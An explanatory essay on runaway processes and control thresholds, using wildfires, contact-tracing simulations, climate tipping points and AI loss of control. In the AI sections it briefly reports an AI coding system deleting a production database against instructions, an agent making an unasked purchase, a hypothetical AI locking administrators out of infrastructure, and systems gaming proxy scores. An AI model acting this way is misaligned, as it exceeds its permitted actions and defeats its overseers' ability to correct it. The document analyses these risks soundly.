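# Runaway processes and Goodhart's law: why something controllable when small can grow beyond control

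## Feedback, thresholds and what it means to lose control

A runaway process keeps growing through its own feedback after the original push has stopped. In a wastebasket fire, for example, a match lights the paper, and the burning paper heats whatever is next to it until that burns too, without a second match. At this stage one person can deal with the fire. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Choosing and Using Fire Extinguishers* advises householders to try only if the fire is small and has not spread beyond a single object, such as a pan or a wastebasket, and if a few other conditions hold, including that someone has called the fire department and the way out is clear. Otherwise, it advises them to leave. Portland Fire & Rescue's *Portable Fire Extinguisher Guide* says that most home extinguishers reach 6 to 10 feet and are empty after 8 to 10 seconds.

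A table from the US Department of Agriculture sorts forest fires by flame length. Flames of 3 to 4 feet are about the limit for attacking the fire directly, flames of 4 to 6 feet usually require machines or indirect methods, and somewhere above 6 to 8 feet the prospects for direct control "by any means are poor".

The general claim is that some processes are easy to stop or steer while they are small, but impossible to stop with any available response once they grow past a threshold. People have made this claim about epidemics, nuclear reactions, the climate and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Whether it holds in a given case depends on a few quantities that people tend to conflate when they talk about things "spiralling out of control".

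### Feedback, gain and growth

*Appendix 1 glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), written for a large report on tipping points, defines feedback as a closed loop of causes in which a change comes back to amplify or dampen itself. Negative feedback dampens the change. For example, when demand for a good exceeds supply, the price rises and demand falls back. Positive feedback amplifies the change because the effect strengthens its own cause, so growth produces more growth. The word "positive" refers to this amplification, whether or not anyone welcomes the result.

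The strength of a feedback loop matters more than whether one exists. The feedback gain is the amount of new effect that each unit of effect produces in one round of the loop. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) gives the example of one person with COVID-19 who infects four others, who infect sixteen. That is a gain of four, and a gain of g produces g^n new cases in the nth round for each original case. If each case instead led to half a new case on average, the feedback would still be positive, but the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. For any gain below one, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original push. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the push by ten and a gain of 0.99 by a hundred, which may do serious harm, but in both cases the process dies out by itself. It keeps growing without a further push only if the gain is above one.

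So showing that a positive feedback exists is not enough to show that anything will run away. According to Global Tipping Points, only a small subset of amplifying loops in natural and social systems ever becomes strong enough to sustain itself, and even these eventually meet a limit and stop. For example, Natural Resources Canada's *Fire behaviour* says that uncontrolled wildfires last for days to months, until the fuel is gone or rain or snow wets it.

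The gain can also change. A fire needs oxygen, dry fuel and enough heat, and removing any one of them puts it out, so most firefighting works by pushing the gain below one. A fire can also raise its own gain. Intense fires throw burning fragments ahead of themselves that start new fires. According to Natural Resources Canada, the most extreme fires build thunderclouds 10 to 15 kilometres tall, whose dry lightning may start more.

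Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. With a gain of 1.1, a quantity takes a little over seven rounds to double, which is about seven minutes if a round takes a minute and about seven years if it takes a year. For a gain of g, the doubling time is the generation time multiplied by ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same however large the process becomes. The quantity A then grows at a rate proportional to A itself, dA/dt = kA, and its doubling time is ln 2 / k. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by about a thousand.

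Growth can also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A simple model is dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the returns exponent. Growth is exponential when r = 1. When r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the next three, and the equation fits infinitely many doublings into two years. No physical process does that, so presumably something the equation leaves out, such as limited fuel, space or raw material, slows growth before then. When r is between zero and one, the feedback is still positive and growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Much of the argument about AI is over whether r is above or below one.

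### Where a threshold comes from

Abrams and colleagues use "threshold" broadly to mean the level at which an effect begins. The relevant one here is the control threshold, the size or speed beyond which the available response can no longer bring a process back under control. It can arise in three different ways.

One way to lose control is for the gain to rise above one. A spark goes out in a wet forest but spreads in a dry one, because of the change in the forest and not the size of the fire. When the gain is below one, nobody has to respond, but when it is above one, any small start will grow unless somebody does. The remedy is to bring the gain back below one. Near that threshold a small reduction is enough. For example, a cut from 1.05 to 0.95 turns growth into decay.

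A runaway process can also overwhelm the response to it. The wastebasket fire was a runaway process from the first minute, because its gain was above one, but one person could still put it out. As a fire grows, it can exceed the response capacity, which is the most that those in control can remove, repair or check in a given time. The response delay, the time between a change in the process and a response taking effect, adds to the problem because the fire keeps growing while help is on the way. This kind of threshold depends on the responders as much as on the fire. A blaze far beyond one person with ten seconds of extinguisher may be routine for a fire crew, and more crews or earlier alarms move the threshold.

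A system may also have two stable states. A light switch is a crude example. It springs back from a gentle press, but if it is pressed past a certain point, it snaps over by itself and stays there when the finger lets go. Getting it back takes a push the other way. Abrams and colleagues call having two stable states under the same outside conditions bi-stability. The tipping point is the level of outside pressure at which the system moves by itself to the other state. Hysteresis means that the pressure has to go back beyond the tipping point to undo the move. Their glossary also includes a variant that depends on speed, in which the system can leave its state solely because the pressure changes faster than its restoring force can act.

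It matters which of these an argument relies on, because extra response capacity fixes an overwhelmed response but may do little once a switch has flipped. Real cases mix them, though. Surface fires in forests typically spread at less than 0.3 kilometres an hour, and crews manage them at moderate intensity. In conifer stands, an intense surface fire can ignite the treetops and become a crown fire, which moves at up to 6 kilometres an hour and which Natural Resources Canada describes as "often uncontrollable". The fire then has a new way to spread and, at the same time, outpaces the crews.

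Thresholds are also blurrier than the word suggests. Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *Tipping points* quotes Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist at the Alfred Wegener Institute, who objects that the term "tipping point" suggests a precisely definable level. The thresholds in the fire table are blurry too, since it gives bands of flame length in which the odds get worse.

Whether crossing a threshold matters depends on whether anyone can undo the change, and "irreversible" has two senses. In the strict sense, nobody can undo the change by any means, as when a species goes extinct or the only copy of a manuscript burns. In the practical sense, somebody could undo it, but doing so would cost so much or take so long that in effect nobody will. The definition in Abrams and colleagues covers changes that do not reverse under the conditions that triggered them, and changes that take much longer to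 recover from than they took to happen. Both are weaker than the strict sense. The light switch meets the first condition, for example, but anyone can flip it back. Climate scientists' use of the word is therefore not enough to support an argument that depends on a change being permanent.

All this assumes that the people responding can trust their measurements. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it for control. The measures may therefore fail, possibly just when the process has grown strong enough that people need them.

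### Degrees of loss of control

People have lost control of a technology when they can no longer correct, stop or reverse what it does, or can do so only by sacrificing a great deal. Under this definition, loss of control can vary in degree. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most detailed attempt to classify those degrees for AI.

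Even the two definitions of loss of control with the broadest backing disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers things that have already happened, such as an AI coding system wiping a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database deletion.

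Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of loss of control and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

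The lowest level is deviation, which covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. Examples are the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking the user, who had told it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit for deviation is about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of what counts as a national-level event. The Playbook does not count deviation as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios fell below that limit.

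Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and all four scenarios of this kind end in human extinction. The two upper degrees correspond fairly well to the two senses of irreversible.

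The categories are more useful than the graph behind them, because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. The graph therefore cannot show a mild harm that nobody can stop, or an enormous one that is over in a day. They acknowledge that this proxy is imperfect. They also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, but those who expect a gradual loss of control worry, among other things, that we could slowly reach a world where people are alive but no longer decide much. The Playbook does acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the moment when control is lost, especially in advance.

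### Wiener's warning

The worry is much older than current AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing in 1950 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), linked the worry to speed.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes draughts-playing programs that could learn to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, but his argument requires only that a machine be faster than its operators within its range. They may then understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to change the outcome.

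Being able to stop a machine is not enough to control it, because human action is itself a feedback action and needs information about what is going on. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can switch it off on any day and still go bankrupt, because he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene in time, people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. He feared they might not be. A machine that learned strategy from war games, for example, might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. This is close to Goodhart's law, which was named some years later.

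In the terms used above, Wiener described an overwhelmed response. His machines are fast, but nothing in the article makes them grow, and the bottles pile up at a steady rate. A few years later, I. J. Good added the idea that machines might improve machines, creating a feedback loop with its own gain.

### Four views of what happens next

Writers who follow Good expect a sudden loss of control. If AI systems help with the research that produces more capable AI systems, and that loop has a gain above one and a short generation time, capability could pass the control threshold before anyone responds. These writers usually fear what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event.

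A different worry, closer to Wiener's war game, is that the controls themselves could fail. People steer AI systems by scores, tests and approval, all of which are stand-ins for what they want. A system that searches harder for high scores may find ways to get them without doing what people want. This can happen even without explosive growth.

Kasirzadeh argues that an accumulative path is important. Many smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption, interact and weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be extremely powerful for this to happen. In this argument, society has two stable states and can tip from one to the other.

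The view opposed to all of these is that control will not be lost, because the loop in AI research is too weak to sustain itself or soon runs into limits, and because oversight improves along with the systems. The general record of feedback loops supports this view, since most never sustain themselves and none grows forever. But a limit alone does not show that a process will stay under control, since some forest fires stop only when no trees are left to burn. Anyone who relies on a limit to growth in AI has to show that it lies below the control threshold, or that people can raise their capacity to respond quickly enough that growth never reaches the threshold.

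## How a growing process can outrun a limited response

The control threshold depends on how fast the process grows and how fast people can remove it. Let x be the size of the process, such as the number of infected people. Without interference, x grows at a rate of ax per month, where a is the growth rate per unit. People remove u units per month, where u is between 0 and a maximum of U, so dx/dt = ax − u.

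Without the limit U, people could shrink a process of any size by removing a fixed share greater than a every month. With the limit, full effort shrinks the process only if ax is less than U, so x must be below U/a. Below that size, every unit removed leaves less growth to offset the next month, so the same effort shrinks the process faster and faster until x reaches zero. Above it, the process adds more each month than people can remove. Varying the effort over time doesn't help, because holding any back leaves more to grow.

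### What extra capacity buys

Suppose, for illustration, that a process doubles every four months, so that a = ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 a month, and people can remove 10 units a month. The threshold is 10/0.173, or about 58 units. Without removal, a process of 50 units would grow by 8.7 units a month, so people can eliminate it in a little under a year. At 65 units it would grow by 11.3 units a month, which is more than people can remove, so it keeps growing.

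In the first month of full effort, the two cases look much alike. The smaller process falls to just under 49 units and the larger rises to just over 66. But each process's distance from the threshold doubles every four months, so a small difference at the start eventually decides the outcome.

If people double their capacity to 20 units a month, the threshold doubles to about 115 units. A process growing freely gets from 58 to 115 units in four months, so doubling the capacity adds only one doubling time before the process passes the threshold. Ten times the capacity adds a little over 13 months, and in general multiplying capacity by m adds ln m / a.

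Slowing the growth delays the process from reaching the threshold by more than adding capacity does. If one unit grows freely from the start, it reaches the threshold after about 23 months. Doubling the capacity extends that time to 27 months. Halving the growth rate extends it to 55 months, because the threshold doubles and the process also grows more slowly.

Control engineers call a response at its limit "saturated". *Boundary control of cascaded ODE-Heat equations under actuator saturation* (2016), which treats a much more complicated system, uses the term "domain of attraction" for the starting states from which the system returns to zero under such a limit. In the simple model, that domain is every size below U/a.

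Capacity may also keep growing, for example if people respond to an emergency by hiring and training more staff every month. If capacity grows at a rate g, the ratio of the process's size to capacity grows at a rate a − g when nobody intervenes, and the boundary becomes U(t)/(a − g), where U(t) is the capacity at time t. In the example, if capacity doubles every eight months, g is half of a, so the boundary starts at 115 units instead of 58 and rises with capacity.

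If g is at least as large as a, there is no boundary, and people can eventually bring the process to zero from any size. But the process could still be catastrophic before then. Suppose the process starts at 300 units and would double every four months if unchecked, while capacity starts at 10 units a month and doubles at the same rate. The process reaches zero after 30 months, but first it climbs to about 3,800 units, and capacity has to grow about 180-fold.

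### Acting on old information

A delay in the response lowers the threshold. If help takes four months to arrive, the process doubles in that time, so people have to call for help before it passes 29 units instead of 58. If the delay is eight months, they have to call before it passes about 14 units. In general, for a delay of τ, they have to call before it passes (U/a)e^(−aτ).

Even when capacity is unlimited, delay can make it hard to hold something at a chosen level. Let x now be the distance above that level, and suppose people push back in proportion to their latest reading, which is τ old. Then dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ), where k is the strength of the response. If k is below a, the response is too weak even without a delay. If k is above a, people may still be pushing down after x has fallen below zero, because their readings are out of date. They then correct the overshoot too late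 as well, and the swings can keep growing.

Mathematicians already knew that a given response can fail if it comes late enough. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no proportional response, however strong, can stabilize this process once the delay τ reaches 1/a. In the example, that limit is about 5.8 months, the time in which a deviation left alone grows 2.7-fold.

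Even 5.8 months is optimistic, because only a response barely strong enough to work can tolerate a delay close to that long. By the formula in the proof, a response with k twice as large as a can tolerate a delay of about 3.5 months, and one with k five times as large only about 1.6 months. Reacting more strongly to old information therefore makes things worse. But this result is about holding a level. When people want to put a fire out, overshooting is harmless because a fire cannot be smaller than zero, so they can send far more help than the last report seemed to require, if they have it.

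Accurate prediction relaxes the limit. People can predict how big the deviation will be when the response takes effect by multiplying the current reading by e^(aτ) and subtracting what the responses already on their way will remove. Kunisch and Rodrigues use a prediction of this kind to counteract the delay. With a perfect forecast, the response is based on the actual deviation at the time it takes effect, however long the delay.

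Real forecasts have errors, and growth multiplies them too. With a delay of 12 months, or three doublings, an error of 5 units in the reading becomes an error of 40 units in the forecast. The growth rate may also be wrong. If the process doubles every three months instead of four, it will be 16 times as large after a year, not 8 times. A forecast also doesn't add capacity. People can use it to work out that they need to call for help at 29 units, but it can't help them if the process is already at 50.

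Faster-than-exponential growth is harder to control because a rises as x grows. If the returns exponent r is 2, a doubles whenever x doubles, so a longest tolerable delay of 5.8 months shrinks to 2.9. An unchanged schedule of checks can therefore go from adequate to too slow. Extra capacity also provides less additional time. Suppose such a process has the same threshold as before, 58 units, and the same growth rate at that size. Doubling the capacity then raises the threshold only to about 82 units, which adds 1.7 months instead of four.

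### Contact tracing in a simulated epidemic

Contact tracing has a capacity limit because trained staff have to identify, inform and ideally counsel each contact. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) simulated this limit for a country of 80 million people, with values chosen to suit Germany. They divided infected people into a hidden pool, who mix as usual and each infect 1.8 others on average, and a traced pool, who isolate and each infect 0.36. Testing and tracing move people from the hidden pool to the traced one. Because about 15 infections a day arrive from outside, cases can at best stay low and steady rather than fall to zero.

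When tracing works well, it can compensate for up to about 1.9 infections per hidden person. If people mix more than that, cases grow however few there are at the start, so this threshold depends on gain rather than size. The limit on tracing capacity adds a second threshold, which does depend on size and is the U of the simple model. Contreras and colleagues assumed that tracers could find at most 300 infected contacts a day, a limit they reach when the country records 718 new cases a day. Beyond that point, tracers still find 300 a day while the number they miss keeps rising.

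To test the limit, 4,000 hidden infections were added in the simulation, nearly all within a week, to imitate holidaymakers coming home. With the limit at 718 recorded cases a day, tracers contained the surge and cases slowly returned to their old level. With the limit at 470, cases passed it and grew out of control, although the virus and people's behaviour were the same. Even with the higher limit, repeated surges of about 3,300 infections led to a loss of control, though each was manageable alone. This happened at the second surge when they came every six weeks, and at the third when they came every three months.

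Control could also fail without any surge. In another run, people relaxed a little, so that each hidden person infected 2.0 others instead of 1.8. Cases rose slowly for about 100 days, then passed the tracing limit and rose steeply without any further change in behaviour. For the first three months, the relaxation would have looked fairly harmless.

In the simple model, a response that is much stronger than necessary can still shrink the process after reaching its limit, because it reaches that limit well below U/a. These simulations had little margin, since the default of 1.8 infections per hidden person is only just below the critical value. This is presumably why control failed almost as soon as tracing reached its limit. Contreras and colleagues point out that overworked tracers also fall behind, and that tracing no longer works once it takes longer than the virus's generation time of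 four days. Their equations simplify this to a fixed cap.

These results come from simulations, not a recorded outbreak, and the size of the effect depends on how modellers set them up. In *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities*, the acceleration beyond the limit was "only moderate", though still far from negligible. In the same model, improvements to testing and tracing helped less when cases were already high. Adding capacity is not always enough. In the simulations of *Containment of COVID-19*, infections could grow exponentially however many tests were available if testing and tracing caught less than 60% of what they should.

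The threshold applies only to control by tracing. Contreras and colleagues note that a country that has lost control in their sense can regain it with a short, strict lockdown. A lockdown reduces *a*, and if it brings cases back below the limit, tracers can take over again.

### Wildfires that escape the first crew

In wildfire records, a few large fires account for nearly all the area burned. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) cites long-term US figures showing that firefighters contain 97 to 99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares, and that 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned. In Canada, only 3% of fires grow beyond 200 hectares, but they account for 97% of the area burned, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Forest fires*.

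Firefighters call the first few hours of work on a new fire the initial attack. According to *A comparative analysis of wildfire initial attack containment objectives and modelling strategies*, a crew of four to seven people usually does this work in Canada's boreal forests, using pumps and hoses at the fire's edge. *Measuring Initial Attack Suppression Effectiveness through Burn Probability* (2019), a study of Canada's Kootenay National Park, notes that results in this phase "tend to be binary". Either the crew contains the fire quickly, or the fire overwhelms the crew and keeps growing until more help arrives. Three lightning fires in the park in 2017 and 2018 quickly overwhelmed their first crews, and each passed 100 hectares the day it was discovered. The largest burned 18,017 hectares. Rocky peaks, rivers and avalanche paths did much to limit all three.

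Heat is a large part of the reason, since crews can attack a fire directly only while its flames are short. NWCG's *Interpreting Expected Surface Fire Behavior*, a US guide for fire crews, lists only indirect attack, working at a distance from the fire's edge, for flames above 8 feet. An intense fire therefore spreads faster and also reduces U. The simple model is too optimistic here because it treats U and the fire's spread as separate.

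The time to respond is short, too. Of nearly 9,000 North American fires analyzed using hourly satellite data, 60% reached peak intensity in less than 24 hours, according to Narcity's *Climate change is eroding typical nighttime breaks in wildfire activity, study says*. Crews also have to cover many fires at once. In Canada's 2026 season, about 94% of the area that had burned by early August did so within five weeks, according to World Weather Attribution's *Climate change means extreme fire seasons in Canada are here to stay* (2026). A fire service with enough crews for an average week may have far too few during such a period.

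The usual success rates don't show how many fires the crews stopped, however, because they count fires that would have stayed small if nobody came as well as fires that stayed small only because a crew arrived early. Other fires grow large whatever the first crew does. Agencies also define success differently. Canadian agencies count an initial attack as successful if the fire stays below 3 to 5 hectares, whereas the US limit is about 120. To estimate the effect of the crews, the Kootenay study simulated more than 100,000 fires with and without them. In the simulations, crews reduced the average chance that a given spot would burn by 78%, but by only 50% in large stretches of old forest.

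Damage is more concentrated in a few fires in some regions than in others. *Application of the wildland fire emissions inventory system to estimate fire emissions* gives figures for fires too small for a national mapping programme to include. On the US Pacific Coast, these small fires make up 99% of all fires but only about 5% of the area burned. In the northern states, they make up more than 99% of fires and half of the area burned.

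The more serious objection is that the fires that escape may have been different from the start. A fire that begins on a steep slope in a hot wind may be out of reach within minutes, while another could burn for days and never become dangerous. If so, delay alone doesn't explain why some fires grow large. *New Initial Attack Assessment index to quickly evaluate probability of control* supports this with data on 26,907 ignitions in California. It rated fires on a single index of initial attack difficulty, and those in the most difficult class had 90% lower odds of a successful initial attack.

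Size still seems to matter, but less sharply than in the model. The Kootenay study used a formula, derived from interviews with experts, for the chance that a medium-sized crew with helicopter support contains a fire. That chance falls as the fire gets larger, without a sudden drop at any particular size. For a gentle fire of 200 kilowatts per metre of front, it is about 98% if the fire covers one hectare when the crew begins and about 75% if it covers five.

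Wildfires don't fit the doubling arithmetic very well either. If a fire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its perimeter grows by the same amount every hour instead of doubling at regular intervals. Crews can still fall behind, because they can build only a limited length of fireline in an hour. Wildfires are therefore good evidence that a growing process can outrun a limited response, but they give little support to the claim that doubling the response gains one doubling time.

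Firefighters can have some influence on even the largest fires. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* covers 36 fires in and around the southern Rocky Mountains between 2019 and 2023. The four largest made up 84% of the area burned. Subtracting the figures for the other 32 fires from the totals shows that 1,224 of the 2,841 fire lines on those four failed, or 43%. The lines that held may have saved a good deal, even though they did not keep the fires small. It is hard to say how much they saved, and Plantinga et al. (2022) note in *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* that surprisingly little is known about what spending on large fires achieves.

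Successful control can also make later control harder. Kreider and colleagues describe the "fire suppression paradox", in which putting out today's fire leaves fuel that makes a future fire harder to put out. In the model, suppression keeps x small now but raises the value of a later. The recent trend in the American West is compatible with this. KUNM's *The West is seeing fewer wildfires, but they’re more destructive than ever* (2026) reports on research that found 31% fewer fires a year in 2007–2020 than in 1992–2006, but 40% more land burned. The researchers attribute this to human influences and the region's warm, dry conditions, so it would be wrong to attribute it all to past firefighting.

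### What the argument needs

A process gets out of control in this way only if it keeps growing until it reaches the boundary. If growth in the example levels off at 40 units, removing 10 units a month will always be enough. Capacity also has to be fixed or grow more slowly than the process, because there is no boundary if g is at least as large as a. The growth doesn't have to be exponential, as the wildfires show. A system with two stable states needs a different argument, because it can switch from one to the other without outgrowing anyone's capacity.

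Something must also keep people from acting earlier. In the example, one unit of the process takes about three days of full effort to remove, and nobody who saw it and wanted it gone would wait two years. The usual reason is delay, since a virus spreads among people who don't know they have it and a fire crew has to get to the fire. The response can also seem too drastic while the problem is small, and few governments would order a lockdown over a handful of cases. If people can see a process early and are willing to take the measures needed to stop it, they may never find out where the threshold was.

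## The comparison with greenhouse gases

People noticed the build-up of greenhouse gases early and let it continue. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since the late 1950s, and the concentration has risen throughout. Writers who compare AI to greenhouse gases may mean that small contributions add up, that slowly rising pressure can tip a system into another state, or that warming can feed on itself until nobody can stop it. Greenhouse gases certainly accumulate, and parts of the climate probably can tip, but human emissions are very unlikely to cause a true runaway like the one that dried out Venus.

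### Stocks and flows

Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes a year, while the carbon dioxide already in the air is a stock. Like water in a bathtub, the stock rises whenever more flows in than drains out. Suppose people emit 10 units a year, and oceans and plants remove 5. The stock then grows by 5 units a year even if emissions stay constant. If people cut emissions to 8 units, the stock still grows by 3 a year, and it stops growing only when they cut emissions to 5.

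Many educated adults get this wrong. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an excerpt on emissions, concentrations and temperature from a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They then showed the students a scenario in which carbon dioxide rises gradually to 400 parts per million, about 8% above its level in 2000, and levels off by 2100. The students had to sketch how much carbon dioxide nature would remove each year, and then the emissions that would produce the scenario. They knew that emissions at the time were about double the removal.

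For the concentration to level off, emissions had to fall until they equalled removal, whatever rate of removal a student assumed. Yet 84% of the students drew curves that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removal throughout, which is like expecting a bathtub that fills faster than it drains never to overflow. A typical student drew emissions levelling off along with the concentration, apparently assuming that the two curves should look alike. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

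Sterman and Booth Sweeney think this mistake encourages people to wait and see. Anyone who believes the concentration levels off as soon as emissions do will expect late action to work quickly. The experiment doesn't show how much the mistake affects voting, and some students may have had trouble drawing graphs. But they drew the removal curve first, so they could see the line that emissions had to meet.

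But a filling bathtub isn't a runaway process, because the water in it doesn't produce more water. Whatever its level, the water stops rising once someone turns the tap down to the rate of the drain.

Going back gets harder as carbon dioxide accumulates. RealClimate's *Runaway tipping points of no return* (2006), an explainer on a website run by climate scientists, compares carbon dioxide with aerosols, the fine particles in the air. A change in aerosol levels can reverse within weeks of a change in emissions. Carbon dioxide is very unlikely to return to its pre-industrial level in the next few hundred years under any scenario, so its rise is irreversible in practice. Accumulation therefore supports the claim that delay leaves a bigger and longer-lasting problem, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to stop adding to it.

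### A model with two stable states

A simple equation shows how a system can tip:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and μ is the outside pressure on it, such as warming. The x term is a positive feedback, because it pushes the system further in whichever direction it has already moved. The −x³ term limits how far it goes. When μ = 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest nudge sends it to one of the other two states.

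Suppose the system starts in the lower state and μ slowly rises. The lower state changes little at first, but by the time μ reaches 0.385, it has risen from −1 to about −0.58. It then vanishes because the pressure exceeds the system's strongest pull in the other direction, and x climbs to about 1.15, the only stable state left.

Lowering μ to 0.38 doesn't bring the system back. The lower state exists again at that pressure, but so does the upper one, and the system is already in it. Even at μ = 0, x stays at 1. It falls back only once μ drops below −0.385, where the upper state vanishes. Because of this hysteresis, people who raised the pressure from 0 to 0.385 have to lower it by twice as much to undo the change.

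A shock can also tip the system early, and the shock needed gets smaller as the pressure rises. At μ = 0, it has to move x by more than 1, but at μ = 0.3, about 0.45 is enough. Researchers have looked for statistical warning signs that real systems are becoming easier to tip.

The Greenland ice sheet probably behaves somewhat like this. According to a 2006 RealClimate explainer, it snows on Greenland largely because there is already an ice sheet there. If the ice sheet melts substantially, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once gone, the ice sheet would be unlikely to grow back even in the climate of 2006, let alone in a warmer one.

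### Tipping points in the climate

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for current evidence. This review defines a climate tipping point as a warming threshold beyond which change in part of the climate system becomes self-perpetuating. It lists 16 such parts, or "tipping elements" (Tandon, 2022, *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*). It groups them by whether their best-estimate threshold is below 2°C of warming, between 2 and 4°C, or 4°C and above.

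These thresholds are very uncertain. When the review came out, the world had warmed by about 1.1°C, which was already within the lower end of some of the review's ranges. *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022), from the Earth Commission, whose members co-wrote the review, says the world was therefore at risk of passing five tipping points. A risk of this kind means the threshold may lie below the present temperature or well above it.

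The evidence is now stronger for coral reefs. According to a summary by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the second Global Tipping Points Report (2025), by 160 scientists from 23 countries, concludes that warm-water reefs are passing their tipping point and that widespread dieback is under way. According to IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point*, the report puts the threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Even if warming stops at 1.5°C, the chance that the reefs pass the threshold is over 99%.

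Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) calls the tipping point "officially passed", which is a little too definite. Present warming is near the top of the estimated range for the threshold but still inside it, and small refuges of coral may survive. The figures also don't establish hysteresis. According to IFLScience, the reefs' only hope is for warming to return to 1°C, which is below the central estimate of the threshold. But 1°C is also the bottom of the range, so the target may just reflect caution about where the threshold lies.

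### Crossing a threshold without tipping

A system can still recover after the pressure passes its tipping point if people cut the pressure soon enough. Suppose the pressure μ in the equation rises slightly above 0.385 and is held at 0.395. The system starts at x = −0.58, where the lower state vanished, and barely moves at first. It takes about 12 units of time to reach x = 0. If people cut the pressure to zero before then, the system returns to the lower state. If they can cut it only to 0.3, they have about 10 units of time, because at that pressure the dividing line between the two states is at x = −0.34. The timing of the point of no return therefore depends on how far people can cut the pressure.

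A larger overshoot leaves less time. If μ exceeds 0.385 by 0.04 instead of 0.01, the system reaches x = 0 in a little over 5 units of time, roughly half as long.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, apply the same idea to warming that peaks and then settles at 1.5°C. If the overshoot rises and falls symmetrically, the system stays in its old state as long as

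χ < 16τ²/t²

where t is the time that warming spends above the threshold, and τ is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at 1.5°C. χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance from 1.5°C to the threshold. If the overshoot is a quarter of that distance, warming can stay above the threshold for up to 8τ. If it equals the distance, the limit is 4τ.

One study used a simple model to compare two warming paths for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. It assumed a threshold of 4°C, the middle of a published range of 3 to 5°C. When warming peaked at 5°C but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres a second and never recovered. When warming peaked at 6°C but settled in 1,150 years, the flow fell sharply but then recovered, because the peak was shorter.

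Fast systems such as the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can withstand an overshoot for much less time, only decades or even years in these models. Ritchie and colleagues show that the same warming can affect fast and slow systems very differently. A peak of 3.5°C that takes 350 years to settle melts the ice cap but doesn't cause the forest to die back, because the warming never crosses the forest's threshold. If warming peaks at 5°C and settles in 120 years, the forest dies back but the ice cap survives.

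They caution that the models are deliberately simple, that most have only one timescale, and that none includes one tipping element setting off another. Cooling the planet as fast as some of the safe paths require may also be impossible with available technology. The slow systems may be faster than the models assume. The climate scientist James Hansen thinks the overturning circulation could shut down within decades, and he criticises the IPCC for relying on models that take millennia to respond. If he is right about the speed, there is far less room to overshoot that threshold safely.

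### Venus and runaway warming

Venus is the standard example of a runaway greenhouse. *Runaway Climate* (Hansen, 2026) explains that the planet once had an ocean. Ultraviolet light split water molecules high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen escaped to space. Without an ocean, Venus lost the process that returns volcanic carbon dioxide to the crust as limestone. Carbon dioxide built up until the surface pressure was 90 times Earth's. Greenhouse warming on Venus is now about 500°C, compared with about 33°C on Earth.

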